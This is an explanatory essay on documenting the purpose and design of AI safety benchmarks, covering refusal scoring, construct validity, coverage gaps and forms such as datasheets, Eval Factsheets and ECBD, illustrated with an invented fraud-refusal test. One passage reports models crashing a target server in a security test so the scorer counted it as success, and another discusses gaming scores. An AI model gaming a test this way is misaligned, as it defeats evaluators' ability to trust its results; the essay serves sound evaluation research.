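# Documenting what an AI safety test set was designed to probe

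## What is the difference between what a safety test contains and what it was designed to probe?

A safety test set is a fixed collection of inputs, usually written prompts, with rules for scoring an AI model's responses. People call it a benchmark when its makers publish it so that others can compare models. Existing sets cover toxic language, social bias, help with crime or weapons, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safeguards. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. The uses these developers had in mind included measuring progress, comparing models and holding the companies behind them accountable.

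HarmBench, released in 2024, is a typical example. Its 400 prompts cover cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, harassment, misinformation and a few other areas, and a model does well by declining them. HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers, averages each model's scores on HarmBench and four other test sets. Anyone can read HarmBench's prompts, but it is much harder to learn from them why the makers chose these 400, what they left out, and what they think a high score would prove.

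### How a response becomes a score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines a refusal as a model declining a task because of its safeguards. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, uses a narrower definition, under which the model must object that the request is harmful, illegal, dangerous, unethical or disallowed. A response that only says the model lacks some ability does not count.

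The simplest way to spot refusals is to search responses for stock apology phrases. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of more than seven million prompt-response pairs, describes such rules as inadequate for soft refusals, partial help, and answers that open with a safety warning and then comply. Many evaluators therefore use a second language model, known as a judge, to identify refusals according to written criteria.

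Under the judging criteria in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a disclaimer followed by the harmful instructions counts as compliance, and so does a fictional story that contains them. A reply that stays on topic but contains nothing usable counts as a refusal. The judge can also mark a response ambiguous, which keeps it in the total but counts it as neither. A model that refused 95 of 100 harmful requests and gave five ambiguous replies would therefore have a harmful-compliance rate of zero.

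Other judges grade on a scale, so someone has to choose a cut-off. HELM Safety averages the scores of two judge models on a five-point rubric. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard's HarmBench results and counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. *Before Retrieval Begins* counts a response as harmful if it scores 3 or above on a five-point harm scale. Three judge models applying that rubric all agreed on 87.2 percent of a sample of responses.

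The last step is adding up the results. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 percent rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of responses that fall into one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless.

### Constructs, validity and gaps

People who run a safety test of 400 prompts usually hope the responses will reveal some general property of the model, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. They rarely care about the particular prompts. Psychologists, who first met this problem with traits like personality, call such a property a construct, meaning something an investigator cannot observe directly and has to infer from behaviour.

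Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a test's scores. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) takes essentially this definition from the professional standards for educational testing. Because validity depends on how the scores are interpreted, the same test can be valid for one claim but not for another. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom gives a stricter, causal definition, under which a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

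Consistent scores do not show that a test measures what it was designed to measure. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes an imaginary coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its makers took the problems from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that trained on that site, so the benchmark reliably measures memory of particular solutions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can also reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out parts of what it is meant to measure.

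A coverage gap is a case that falls within a test's stated purpose but that its items test too little or not at all. The textbook's example is a "reasoning" benchmark made up entirely of arithmetic word problems. Readers need to know a test's purpose to tell which omissions are gaps. A lack of Swahili prompts, for example, is a gap if the test is meant to measure how a model behaves worldwide, but not if it is meant to measure how the model behaves in English.

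Naming a construct does not settle what it means, especially in safety. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and gave "harmlessness" as an example of a target with a contested definition. Li and colleagues interviewed a developer working on a mental-health benchmark, who reported that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm.

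### Content and design

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, divide a benchmark into two components, content and design. The content consists of the prompts, the answer keys, the rule for matching a response to the key, and the procedure that turns item scores into a total. The design consists of the construct the makers want to measure and the evidence linking scores to that construct.

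It also makes sense to count a test's intended use and the reasons for its makers' choices as design. Liu and colleagues ask benchmark makers to settle the intended use first, meaning which models the test is for, who will use the results, and how those people should interpret them. They also ask makers to justify their choices. The following example applies the division to an invented test about fraud.

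| Part of the test | In the fraud test | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 requests for help with fraud | Content |
| Answer key | The right response to each one is a refusal | Content |
| Scoring rule | A judge model marks each response "refused" or "complied" | Content |
| Aggregation | The percentage refused | Content |
| Construct | The property that the makers hope the percentage reflects | Design |
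| Intended use | For instance, helping a bank choose a model for its customers | Design |
| Reasons for choices | Why 100 prompts, why in English, why these kinds of fraud | Design |
| Validity evidence | For instance, a comparison with how the model treats real fraudsters | Design |

The distinction between content and design is a little unclear for scoring. Truong and colleagues include the matching rule in content when they define their terms, but list "scoring criteria" under design when they argue for openness. The simplest fix is to treat the rule as content and the reasons for it as design. For example, the rule that a fictional frame does not excuse harmful instructions would be content, and the makers' reasons for adopting it would be design. A reader who has only the rule must guess at those reasons.

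### What a score of 95 supports

Suppose all 100 requests in the fraud test are plainly worded. Each user openly asks for something like a phishing email or a fake invoice to cheat a supplier, and a model refuses 95 of the requests. The test's makers could have had at least three purposes in mind.

The makers might have wanted to know whether the model refuses plain requests. A score of 95 out of 100 is direct evidence that it does, though with limits. Bean and colleagues describe the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. If the makers drew their 100 at random from a large pool of plain requests, standard statistics puts the refusal rate for the whole pool between about 89 and 98 percent. That range means little if they wrote down the first 100 requests that came to mind. The score is also no evidence that the model can tell fraud from honest business,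 because a model that refused every message would score 100. To test that, the makers would need to add harmless versions of the same requests, which is how XSTest, another set in HELM Safety, works.

Perhaps the designers wanted to test the harder skill of recognising fraud that the prompt doesn't name. For example, a user might ask for a friendly letter warning pensioners that their accounts will close unless they phone to confirm their details, without mentioning a scam. The score of 95 is almost no evidence of this skill, because all 100 prompts make the fraud explicit, and a model that merely reacts to words like "phishing" and "fake" could earn the same score.

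A test set's makers may have wanted to check that the model behaves the same way across countries because their company has customers in many of them. If the prompts are all in English and mention no country, the score doesn't measure this. A test with ten prompts for each of ten countries could still mislead if the makers reported only the total. A score of 95 refusals out of 100 could come from a model that fails once in each of five countries, or from one that refuses everything in nine countries and only half the requests in the tenth. The makers would have to report each country separately, and ten prompts per country would still be very few.

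### Why the prompts rarely settle the purpose

The prompts alone may not show what a test set was designed to probe. The 100 plain requests here could be meant to test how models respond to plain requests. They could also be the control half of an experiment on fraud that a request doesn't name, which would compare them with disguised versions to see how far refusals fall when the giveaway words disappear. Or they could be the plain English set in a study of differences between countries, for comparison with translations.

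A quarter of HarmBench's prompts ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues observe that whether a model does so depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and much less on whether it refuses the request as harmful. A model can pass these items because it has a firm policy or because it never memorised the text, and HarmBench's single score doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

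Collecting more responses to a test does not necessarily show what it measures. Stanford AIMS Lab gives an example with four items in two pairs, where models that do well on one pair tend to do well on the other. One theory is that the pairs measure two separate but related abilities. Another is that all four items measure a single general ability, and each pair also measures something specific to that pair. Both theories can predict exactly the same correlations, so the correlations cannot show which is right.

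Omissions are even harder to interpret, because a missing item leaves no trace. Suppose the fraud test has no disguised requests. The makers may never have thought of them, ruled them out of scope, or held them back for a private version. They may also have written thirty and discarded them because the human raters could not agree on which were fraudulent. This last explanation is realistic. Li and colleagues note that makers of safety benchmarks often exclude borderline cases by requiring a minimum level of agreement between raters, and disguised fraud is borderline almost by definition. The published file would be the same in every case, but a reader who knew the reason for the omission would trust the score more or less depending on what it was.

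A safety test's makers have to state what it was designed to probe in a record separate from the test items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) attributes part of the confusion about what benchmark scores mean to documentation that doesn't explicitly state what the benchmark is meant to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start, and to acknowledge what they exclude. One established form for such a record is the datasheet, a questionnaire that a dataset's makers answer about its origins and uses.

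### Two claims about publishing the design

Those who want makers to publish this information claim that it helps outsiders find gaps. Truong and colleagues argue that mismatches between a benchmark's label and its items stay hidden when outsiders can't see the design. If the makers of the fraud test write that they meant to measure recognition of unnamed fraud, any reader can see that 100 plain requests would not measure that. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier audit of stereotyping benchmarks that found items stating true facts, such as that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim. That statement is a bad item only because the test was meant to measure stereotyping.

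The opposing worry is that publishing a test's design helps people game it by raising the score without improving the property the test is meant to measure. The best-known cause of inflated scores is contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. This can happen without bad intent, because developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which includes public benchmarks. Truong and colleagues recall that in 2023 GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming-contest site and none of ten recent ones.

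Contamination, however, happens when a model trains on the test's content. Knowing the design would help a developer raise the score in another way. A developer who reads that the fraud test uses only plain requests in English could write thousands of new ones, train the model to refuse them, and reach 100 without ever seeing a test item. That is honest improvement if the makers only wanted to measure refusal of plain requests, but it is gaming if they meant the score to stand for resistance to fraud in general, because the model would still write the pensioners' letter.

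In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman found that models sometimes crashed the target server in a security test where the task was to exploit a specific flaw. The scoring program counted this as success in at least 4.8 percent of the logs for that benchmark.

Truong and colleagues recommend publishing a test's design but keeping its items secret. This is good advice only if outsiders actually find gaps when they read the design, and if the design alone is little help to anyone trying to game the test. Their case rests on economic theory and a handful of case studies, so both conditions remain open empirical questions.

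## What do datasheets and evaluation cards ask about a test's purpose?

Since 2018, researchers have proposed at least six forms for recording what a dataset or test contains and what its makers built it for. The oldest, the datasheet, covers any dataset, whether for training or testing models. The other five date from 2024 to 2026 and deal with tests or their results. Most of the six have a question about what the test is for. Very few of their questions concern why the makers built it the way they did, and none of the forms has a field for the options the makers rejected.

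### Datasheets

Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet with every part, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that dataset creators do the same. Their questionnaire has seven sections, which follow the stages of a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They revised it over about two years, partly by watching product teams at two American technology companies try to fill it in, and reworded questions that people could answer with just yes or no.

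The first question in a datasheet's motivation section is "For what purpose was the dataset created?" Makers should add whether they had a particular task in mind and whether they wanted to fill a particular gap. The rest of that section covers who built the dataset and who paid for it. Purpose comes up again in the section on uses, where makers list other tasks the data could serve and answer "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?"

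Some of the most revealing questions about a safety test appear outside the section on purpose. If the items are a sample from a larger set, the makers must identify that set, state whether the sample represents it, and explain why if it doesn't. They must also give reasons for any recommended split into training and test data, and describe any cleaning, including the removal of items. An account of the removed items is specific to one test set, so it is more informative than a stated purpose such as "to test whether models refuse harmful requests", which would fit dozens.

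A datasheet does not cover how a test is scored or how its scores should be interpreted. A safety test's developers could record in the composition section that the right response to each prompt is a refusal. But the datasheet has no questions about how a judge recognises a refusal, what property the refusal rate is meant to measure, or what evidence links the rate to that property. Gebru and colleagues stated in a January 2020 draft that a datasheet does not demonstrate construct validity, although it may contain enough information to reveal a lack of it.

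The same draft includes an example of this, a datasheet that Gebru and colleagues compiled from published material for Labeled Faces in the Wild. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released this set of 13,233 news photographs in 2007 for developing and testing software that judges whether two pictures show the same person. Gebru and colleagues recorded its purpose as studying face recognition in uncontrolled conditions, with the age, gender and race of the people also left uncontrolled. They also cited a 2014 measurement by other researchers, which found that about 78 percent of the people were male, 84 percent were white, and under 2 percent were aged 20 or younger. Given both answers, a high score would be weak evidence of how well software recognises children.

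### BenchmarkCards

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for documenting the test itself. It defines a benchmark as a dataset together with its metrics and processing steps, so the template has fields for the metrics, how the score is calculated, and how to interpret high and low values.

The template's section on purpose has five fields: goal, audience, tasks, limitations and out-of-scope uses. It defines the goal as the "primary objective and intended impact of the benchmark", and out-of-scope uses as "applications or interpretations that misrepresent the benchmark". A separate section on targeted risks uses the vocabulary of the AI Risk Atlas, IBM's catalogue of AI risks. For a safety test, this section comes closest to stating what the test is meant to measure. But a risk category such as fraud only identifies a topic, so readers still can't tell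 whether the makers wanted to measure refusal of open requests, recognition of hidden ones, or something else.

A shared vocabulary makes it easier to compare tests. Sokol and colleagues mapped more than 130 benchmarks onto existing lists of risks and found many tests for bias but few for effects on jobs. That is a gap in the field as a whole, but finding one within a single test takes more detail about what its makers wanted it to test.

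The sample cards show that a card's usefulness depends on how well its questions are answered. The card for BBQ gives the test's goal as measuring social biases in question-answering models, and its limitations as covering only certain kinds of bias and being specific to US English. Both answers would help someone deciding whether to use the test. But the entry under out-of-scope uses is "Deploying models without addressing biases", which is advice about models rather than a warning about misreading a BBQ score. A more useful entry might have been that a good score doesn't support claims about bias in, say, India. The card for RealToxicityPrompts, a test of toxic text generation, has the same problem, because its entry is a warning against using generated text without reviewing it.

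Sokol and colleagues intend benchmark authors to complete the cards, but for their own study they generated drafts from published papers and asked the benchmark authors to check them. The template has no field for the reasons behind a choice. In the accompanying text, Sokol and colleagues invite benchmark authors to write down assumptions, such as which demographic groups they considered and how they settled disagreements between annotators.

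### EvalCards and Eval Factsheets

EvalCards and Eval Factsheets, two forms released within weeks of each other in late 2025, have names that are easy to confuse. An EvalCard describes one model's results on many tests, while an Eval Factsheet describes one test.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report test results and found that basic details were often missing or scattered. Its card is meant to be easy for developers to write and for people without technical training to follow. For each result, the developer enters an ability, the benchmark's name, the metric, the score and how they prompted the model. Other fields cover the languages tested and any risk assessment by an outside party.

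The only information such a card gives about the construct a test measures is the label in the ability column. The sample card for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists three tests under "Knowledge", with scores of 61.3, 23.2 and 56.5. The prompting differed between the tests, which may explain some of the spread, but the card has no place to state what each test's makers meant by knowledge. The card lists a single score of 80.6 under "Safety". Dhar and colleagues traced it to an average over six datasets but could not find the separate results, so they could not tell how the model did on toxicity or bias. The safety rows on their cards for Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0 are blank because they found no safety benchmark results in the documents they examined.

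Dhar and colleagues suggest that developers link each benchmark listed in an EvalCard to a BenchmarkCard or to a completed checklist from ECBD, Liu and colleagues' framework, where one exists. They don't expect the EvalCard itself to explain the tests.

*Eval Factsheets*, by Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta (2025), goes further into purpose. It sorts the characteristics of a test into five dimensions and turns these into 27 questions. Context covers who made the test and when, Scope covers what it evaluates, Structure covers the data, and Method covers the procedure and the judge. Alignment covers whether the test is reliable and valid, not whether AI systems are aligned with human values.

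Bordes and colleagues distinguish four purposes a test can have. Engineers developing a model want quick, detailed feedback on what went wrong. People choosing between models need clear score differences on tasks like their own. Before deployment, operators and regulators care most about rare but serious failures, and researchers want strong evidence of construct validity. These needs often conflict. A test with 100 fraud requests might be good for spotting a drop in refusals between two versions of a model but poor for showing that a bank's customers will be safe.

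In the online version of Meta's *Eval Factsheet*, makers select the test's intended use from a list and then follow the instruction "Name the specific capabilities your evaluation targets". They also pick broader properties, of which the paper lists fourteen, including safety. Near the end, they have to describe the steps they took to ensure construct validity, such as expert review, pilot studies or correlation with known measures. They can then score the test against a construct validity checklist, which Bordes and colleagues take from the review by Bean and colleagues.

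The form also has an open field for known weaknesses and another with the instruction "List related benchmarks and explain how your evaluation differs or improves upon them". An answer to the second could reveal some of the makers' reasoning, but it would compare the test with other people's tests and leave out other versions the makers considered.

Bordes and colleagues filled in three sample cards, and the answers vary a lot in quality. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems from OpenAI. The validation entry on its card says that experienced programmers wrote the problems by hand and that several test cases check each one. This is evidence that the problems are sound, but not that solving them reflects programming ability more generally. The entry on limitations is much more useful because it rules out using HumanEval to judge the quality of production code or the design of complex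 systems. The card for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, likewise says that it is unsuitable for assessing safety because it has no test for harmful outputs.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects 730 recommendations that other researchers published in 52 papers and arranges them by stage of a test's life: design, before execution, execution, lifecycle, and reporting and publication. The design stage includes the test's goals, the constructs it tests and their context, as well as validity, item development and preregistration, which means lodging a dated plan before starting the work. As written, this framework covers more of a test's design than any of the earlier forms.

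The platform that Reuel and colleagues built on the framework is narrower. They argue that researchers have made little use of forms filled in by hand, so their software assembles each card from existing records. It combines test descriptions from automatically generated BenchmarkCards with databases of results and models. They included only items that are likely to appear in published material. Decisions that makers take before running a test, such as commitments to a protocol, belong in separate preregistration systems, and the card has a field for a link to one.

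Readers of the platform learn about a test's purpose mainly from the goal field that the software imports. The default view condenses the test's description under three headings: "What it measures", "Main caveat" and "Intended for". Reuel and colleagues say their fields cover definitions of constructs, but the imported template has no field with that name.

Evaluation cards are more precise about what a score refers to. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The same approach can separate a safety suite's results by type of risk. This tells readers which content a score covers, but not what the test's makers wanted that content to measure.

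Gebru and colleagues would probably object to assembling documentation automatically. They argued against automating datasheets because they wanted the questions to make people think about a dataset while they could still change it. Reuel and colleagues are more concerned that readers get some record of every test, including those whose makers would never fill in a form. Their approach makes sense for comparing published results across hundreds of tests, but it is a poor way to find out what makers intended, because software can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

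### The healthcare BenchmarkCards

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) use the name BenchmarkCards for a different form in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. They are concerned that medical benchmarks rest on assumptions about how people will use a model, and that benchmark makers seldom state these assumptions.

Raman and colleagues' main example is a randomised trial, led by Andrew Bean, of chatbots as medical assistants for the general public. When models received all the relevant facts in a single prompt, they identified the patient's condition 95 percent of the time. When members of the public described the symptoms in conversation, the figure fell to 34 percent, no better than for people who had no chatbot. Raman and colleagues estimated how much of this 61-point drop came from each of the test's assumptions by relaxing them in turn. Accuracy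 fell to 83 percent with questions that patients had written and to 64 percent when these became conversations. They attribute the remaining 30 points to what happened between the model's answer and the person's decision. They caution that each assumption's share depends on the order in which they are relaxed, and that the numbers may not apply in other settings.

"Task" assumptions concern the conversation itself, and a better benchmark could fix them. "Outcome" assumptions concern what people do afterwards, which no set of prompts can reveal. The card has six sample questions. Benchmark makers first state the intended use case, who created the examples, whether each example contains all the information needed, and whether the exchange runs over several turns. The last two questions are "Does the benchmark treat LLM output as the final decision?" and "What outcome is measured?"

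A benchmark's makers record their assumptions on an evaluation card once. Anyone considering deploying a model then records in a second column whether each assumption holds in their own setting. On the card for the trial's benchmark, the makers state that the examples came from experienced physicians and that the model's output counts as the final decision, while the practitioner notes that patients will write their own questions and make their own decisions. The second column gives the card an advantage over a datasheet's question about unsuitable tasks, because the makers don't have to foresee every use. Raman and colleagues have yet to test whether the cards improve anyone's decisions.

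### How the forms compare

The table covers the questions and fields on each form. For Evaluation Cards, it describes the platform unless it mentions the wider framework.

| Form | Who fills it in | What it describes | Construct | Reasons for choices | Known exclusions | Rejected alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets, from Gebru and colleagues | The dataset's makers, sometimes outsiders | Data | No, only purpose and task | For a few choices, such as data splits | Yes: removed items and unsuitable tasks | No |
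| BenchmarkCards, from Sokol and colleagues | The test's makers, sometimes from an automatic draft | A test | Partly, through the goal and targeted risks | No | Yes: limitations and out-of-scope uses | No |
| EvalCards, from Dhar and colleagues | The model's developer | One model's results | No, only a short label | No | No | No |
| Eval Factsheets, from Bordes and colleagues | The test's makers, sometimes outsiders | A test | Yes: capabilities and validation steps | No, except differences from related tests | Yes: known weaknesses | No |
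| Evaluation Cards, from Reuel and colleagues | Mostly software, from existing records | Tests, runs and results | In the framework; on the platform, mainly through the goal | No | Yes: limitations and out-of-scope uses | No |
| Healthcare BenchmarkCards, from Raman and colleagues | The test's makers, then each practitioner | A test's assumptions about use | Partly, through the use case and the outcome | No | Partly, through mismatches with deployment | No |

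### The fraud test on two forms

Suppose the makers of the fraud test wanted to help a bank choose a model that recognises fraud, including fraud that the user doesn't name, but dropped their 30 disguised requests because the raters disagreed about them. They then filled in a datasheet, honestly but briefly:

- Purpose: to test whether language models refuse to help with fraud.
- Gap: existing safety tests contain few requests about fraud.
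- Sample: a selection from all possible English requests for help with fraud. It isn't representative, because every request names the fraud openly.
- Cleaning: we removed 30 disguised requests after raters disagreed about them.
- Unsuitable tasks: testing models in languages other than English.

Readers learn from this datasheet that the test has no disguised requests, and why, but not that a language model did the scoring or whether a response that opens with a warning and then complies counts as a refusal. The phrase "refuse to help with fraud" is also too vague to tell whether losing the disguised requests damaged the test or only removed items that didn't belong in it.

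The same makers might complete an Eval Factsheet like this:

- Intended use: choosing between models.
- Capabilities: recognising and refusing requests for help with fraud.
- Judge: a language model marks each response "refused" or "complied".
- Validation: two fraud investigators reviewed the 100 requests.
- Known weaknesses: all requests are in English and state the fraud openly.
- Related benchmarks: HarmBench, which covers many kinds of harm in less depth.

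Here the makers claim that the test measures recognition of fraud, but a few lines later they admit that every request states the fraud openly. A reader at the bank would conclude that a score of 95 does not support the claim. The investigators' review in the validation entry suggests that the requests describe real kinds of fraud, but it isn't evidence that models with high scores would spot a disguised scam.

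The Eval Factsheet has no field for removed items, so it omits the 30 discarded requests, and the reader will probably assume that the makers never wrote any disguised requests. The form also depends heavily on how candid the makers are about weaknesses. If the only weakness they had listed was "English only", the bank would have had little reason to doubt that the test measured recognition.

A reader with both documents would know most of what matters about this test, but not why its makers thought 100 plain requests were enough, or whether they had considered keeping the disguised requests and hiring raters with more experience of fraud. Doing that might have saved the part of the test the bank most needed.

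### Before building and afterwards

The timing of a statement of purpose affects what a reader can learn from it. If the fraud test's makers had written theirs on the first day, they would have mentioned fraud that the user doesn't name, and readers could see that the published test doesn't cover it. If they wrote it after dropping the disguised requests, they might well have described the test as measuring whether models refuse open requests for help with fraud. That description would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it that the test had a coverage gap.

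Makers can have honest reasons to change a test's stated purpose, since they learn things while building it. The narrower description is a better guide to what a score of 95 supports, but it causes problems if it replaces the original with no record of the change. Readers would be best served by seeing both statements, their dates and the reason for the change.

None of the six forms requires makers to record a test's purpose before they collect its data. Gebru and colleagues come closest. They advise makers to read the questions on composition and collection before gathering data, so that they can catch problems early, and to write the answers once collection is complete. In the 2020 draft, they recommended reading all the questions at the start and answering each section at the relevant stage. Under either version, makers could write down their purpose months after first considering it.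 An Eval Factsheet includes the test's release date, but not the date its makers decided what to measure.

Many of the sample forms were filled in by people who had no part in building the test, sometimes long afterwards. Bordes and colleagues completed their card for ImageNet, a set of images for testing object recognition, 16 years after its release. Gebru and colleagues had to answer "Unknown" to some questions in their datasheet for a well-known collection of film reviews. Hindsight helps outsiders describe a test's limitations. The ImageNet card mentions outdated categories and the risk that models have trained on the test images, which ImageNet's makers could hardly have reported in 2009. But outsiders can only repeat the purpose that the makers published, or guess at it.

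Preregistration would show when a test's purpose was written down, provided that makers register early enough. The framework by Reuel and colleagues includes preregistration of a test's design and, separately, of the plan for running it and reporting the results. The second plan makes it harder for evaluators to publish only flattering results, but it can't show what the makers originally wanted to build, because the items already exist by then. The framework also has evaluators record any departure from the plan, with a time and a reason, which a reader of the fraud test would need. So far this is mostly theory, since Reuel and colleagues found that no test on their platform had a preregistration link.

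Test makers who worry that an early statement of purpose would reveal too much can register it privately. Reuel and colleagues mention publishing a hash of a private preregistration. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. The makers publish the hash on the first day and the document when the test comes out, so anyone can recompute the hash to check that the document hasn't changed. This proves only that the document existed on the first day. Makers could hash three different statements of purpose and later reveal whichever one suited the finished test, unless they used a registry that lists everything they submit.

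## How can a record justify each design choice?

In the 1990s, Russell Almond, Robert Mislevy and Linda Steinberg at Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker, developed evidence-centered design, a method for recording the reasons behind a test. Liu and colleagues adapted it to AI benchmarks in 2024 as Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (ECBD). Unlike the datasheets and cards, ECBD has a question about the reasons for every part of a test.

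### A test as an argument

*On the Structure of Educational Assessments* (Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond, 2003) starts from the problem of inferring students' general abilities from what they do in a few particular situations. In evidence-centered design, the tester writes out that inference as an argument, using terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The claim is what the tester wants to conclude about the student, the data are the observed responses, and the warrant is the general reason why such data support such a claim.

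Mislevy and Riconscente (2005), in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, illustrate this with a car theft. A witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after one was stolen. The sighting supports the claim that she stole it, but an alternative explanation is that a friend had lent her a different red car.

*An introduction to the use of evidence-centered design in test development* (Zieky, 2014) gives the argument the form "If X, then Y because Z." If an aspiring firefighter drags a 200-pound dummy 45 feet through a smoke-filled hallway within the time limit (X), then the candidate has some of the strength and speed the job requires (Y), because the task reproduces physical parts of the job under realistic conditions (Z). That warrant, Z, hardly needs stating. An intelligence test that has people repeat strings of numbers needs a much fuller warrant, since it isn't obvious why remembering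 numbers should show intelligence. The fraud test is closer to the intelligence test, because refusing 100 typed requests doesn't look much like dealing with real fraudsters.

Evidence-centered design divides the argument among five models, which are simplified descriptions of parts of the test:

- The student model covers the abilities the tester wants to measure.
- The task model covers the situations in which students can show those abilities.
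- The presentation model covers how the tasks appear to students, down to the font size.
- The assembly model covers which tasks go into the test and how many.
- The evidence model covers how the tester scores each response and combines the scores.

Mislevy and Riconscente have designers list the skills they want to measure and the additional skills a task requires, then decide whether to assume the additional skills, measure them too, or keep them out of the test. Separating the two helps testers spot alternative explanations for a result while they can still address them. For instance, a student still learning English may fail a mathematics question because of its wording.

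### The five modules of ECBD

In ECBD, AI models replace students. Test makers first decide the test's intended use, then work through five modules that correspond to the five models above. In the capability module, they define what they want to measure and connect it to the intended use. The content module covers the pool of test items, which should draw out evidence about that capability. The adaptation module covers how they prepare an AI model for the test, for example with instructions or worked examples in the prompt. Some AI models respond badly to certain prompt formats, so a low score may reflect the format rather than the capability.

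In the assembly module, makers choose items from the pool and consider whether these provide enough evidence about every capability they named. The evidence module turns each response into a score (extraction) and combines the scores into a result (accumulation).

For each module, makers must describe what they chose, justify it with a hypothesis about how the choice helps the module do its job, and support that hypothesis with evidence. The evidence can be theoretical, such as earlier work defining a capability, or empirical, such as an experiment comparing automatic scores with human ratings. The best thing about the framework is that it separates justification from evidence. "The prompts are realistic because experienced investigators wrote them" is a justification, but it has no support until someone checks the prompts against real cases.

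Liu and colleagues turned all this into a worksheet of 20 questions. Two are about intended use, three are about each of the first four modules, and six are about the evidence module, because makers have to describe, justify and support both of its parts.

### What three benchmarks left unexplained

Liu and colleagues tried the worksheet on three existing benchmarks. BoolQ is a set of real yes/no queries, SuperGLUE combines eight older datasets into a test of language understanding, and HELM is a much broader benchmark from 2022. None is specifically a safety test, although HELM measures bias and toxicity. For each benchmark, two or three of the researchers filled in the worksheet using the paper that introduced it, and at least two others checked their work.

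The three papers described their choices more often than they justified them, and they rarely gave evidence. All three were vague about who should use the scores and how, and HELM explicitly left interpretation to users. SuperGLUE treated skills such as causal reasoning as obvious parts of general language understanding, without defining them or explaining the connection. HELM did link its overall aim, practical utility, to seven qualities such as accuracy. But it described accuracy as an umbrella term for accuracy-like metrics, which doesn't distinguish the quality being measured from the way it is measured.

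HELM's treatment of social bias is the most relevant case for safety testing. Its makers measured bias with BoolQ, among other datasets, although BoolQ was not designed for that. Liu and colleagues found no justification for the reuse. One of HELM's bias metrics counts words associated with demographic groups in a model's output, such as the surname "Martinez" for Hispanic people, and compares the counts with equal representation. The HELM paper describes the groups and word lists well, but Liu and colleagues found little explanation of why it uses those groups or why equal representation is the right standard. A reader who doubts that standard has no reason to treat the score as a measure of bias, even if they can reproduce it exactly.

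The remaining modules had similar gaps. Only HELM prescribed an adaptation method, which was five worked examples in the prompt. Users of BoolQ and SuperGLUE choose their own, so two published scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. HELM uses at most 1,000 items from each dataset, but Liu and colleagues found no account of how its makers picked them. Makers often defended their metrics only as "standard" or as following earlier work.

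Liu and colleagues read only the three papers, not the benchmarks' websites or code, and the makers may have recorded some of their reasons elsewhere. The findings are therefore better evidence of what readers can learn from the papers than of how carefully the makers thought.

### The fraud test, module by module

Suppose the fraud test's makers complete the worksheet. The test is intended for banks choosing a model for a customer chatbot, and a higher score is meant to indicate that the model will help fewer fraudsters. The table gives one invented answer for each duty, with the two parts of the evidence module on separate rows.

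| Module | Describe | Justify | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Recognising and refusing requests for help with fraud, named or unnamed | Few fraudsters will announce themselves to a bank's chatbot | In one bank's records of scam attempts, most messages never mention fraud |
| Content | A pool of 130 English requests: 100 open and 30 disguised | Open requests test willingness to refuse, and disguised ones test recognition | Two fraud investigators found the 100 open requests realistic |
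| Adaptation | Each model receives one request with no other instructions | Every model faces the same conditions | Changing the prompt format moved no model's score by more than two points |
| Assembly | We used the 100 open requests and dropped the 30 disguised ones | Raters disagreed about the disguised requests, so these had no clear right answer | Raters agreed on 98 of the open requests but only 11 of the disguised ones |
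| Evidence: extraction | A judge model marks each response "refused" or "complied" | A refusal shows that the model recognised the fraud | The judge matched human labels on 96 of 100 responses |
| Evidence: accumulation | The score is the percentage refused | Each kind of fraud costs customers about the same | The bank's losses last year were similar for each kind |

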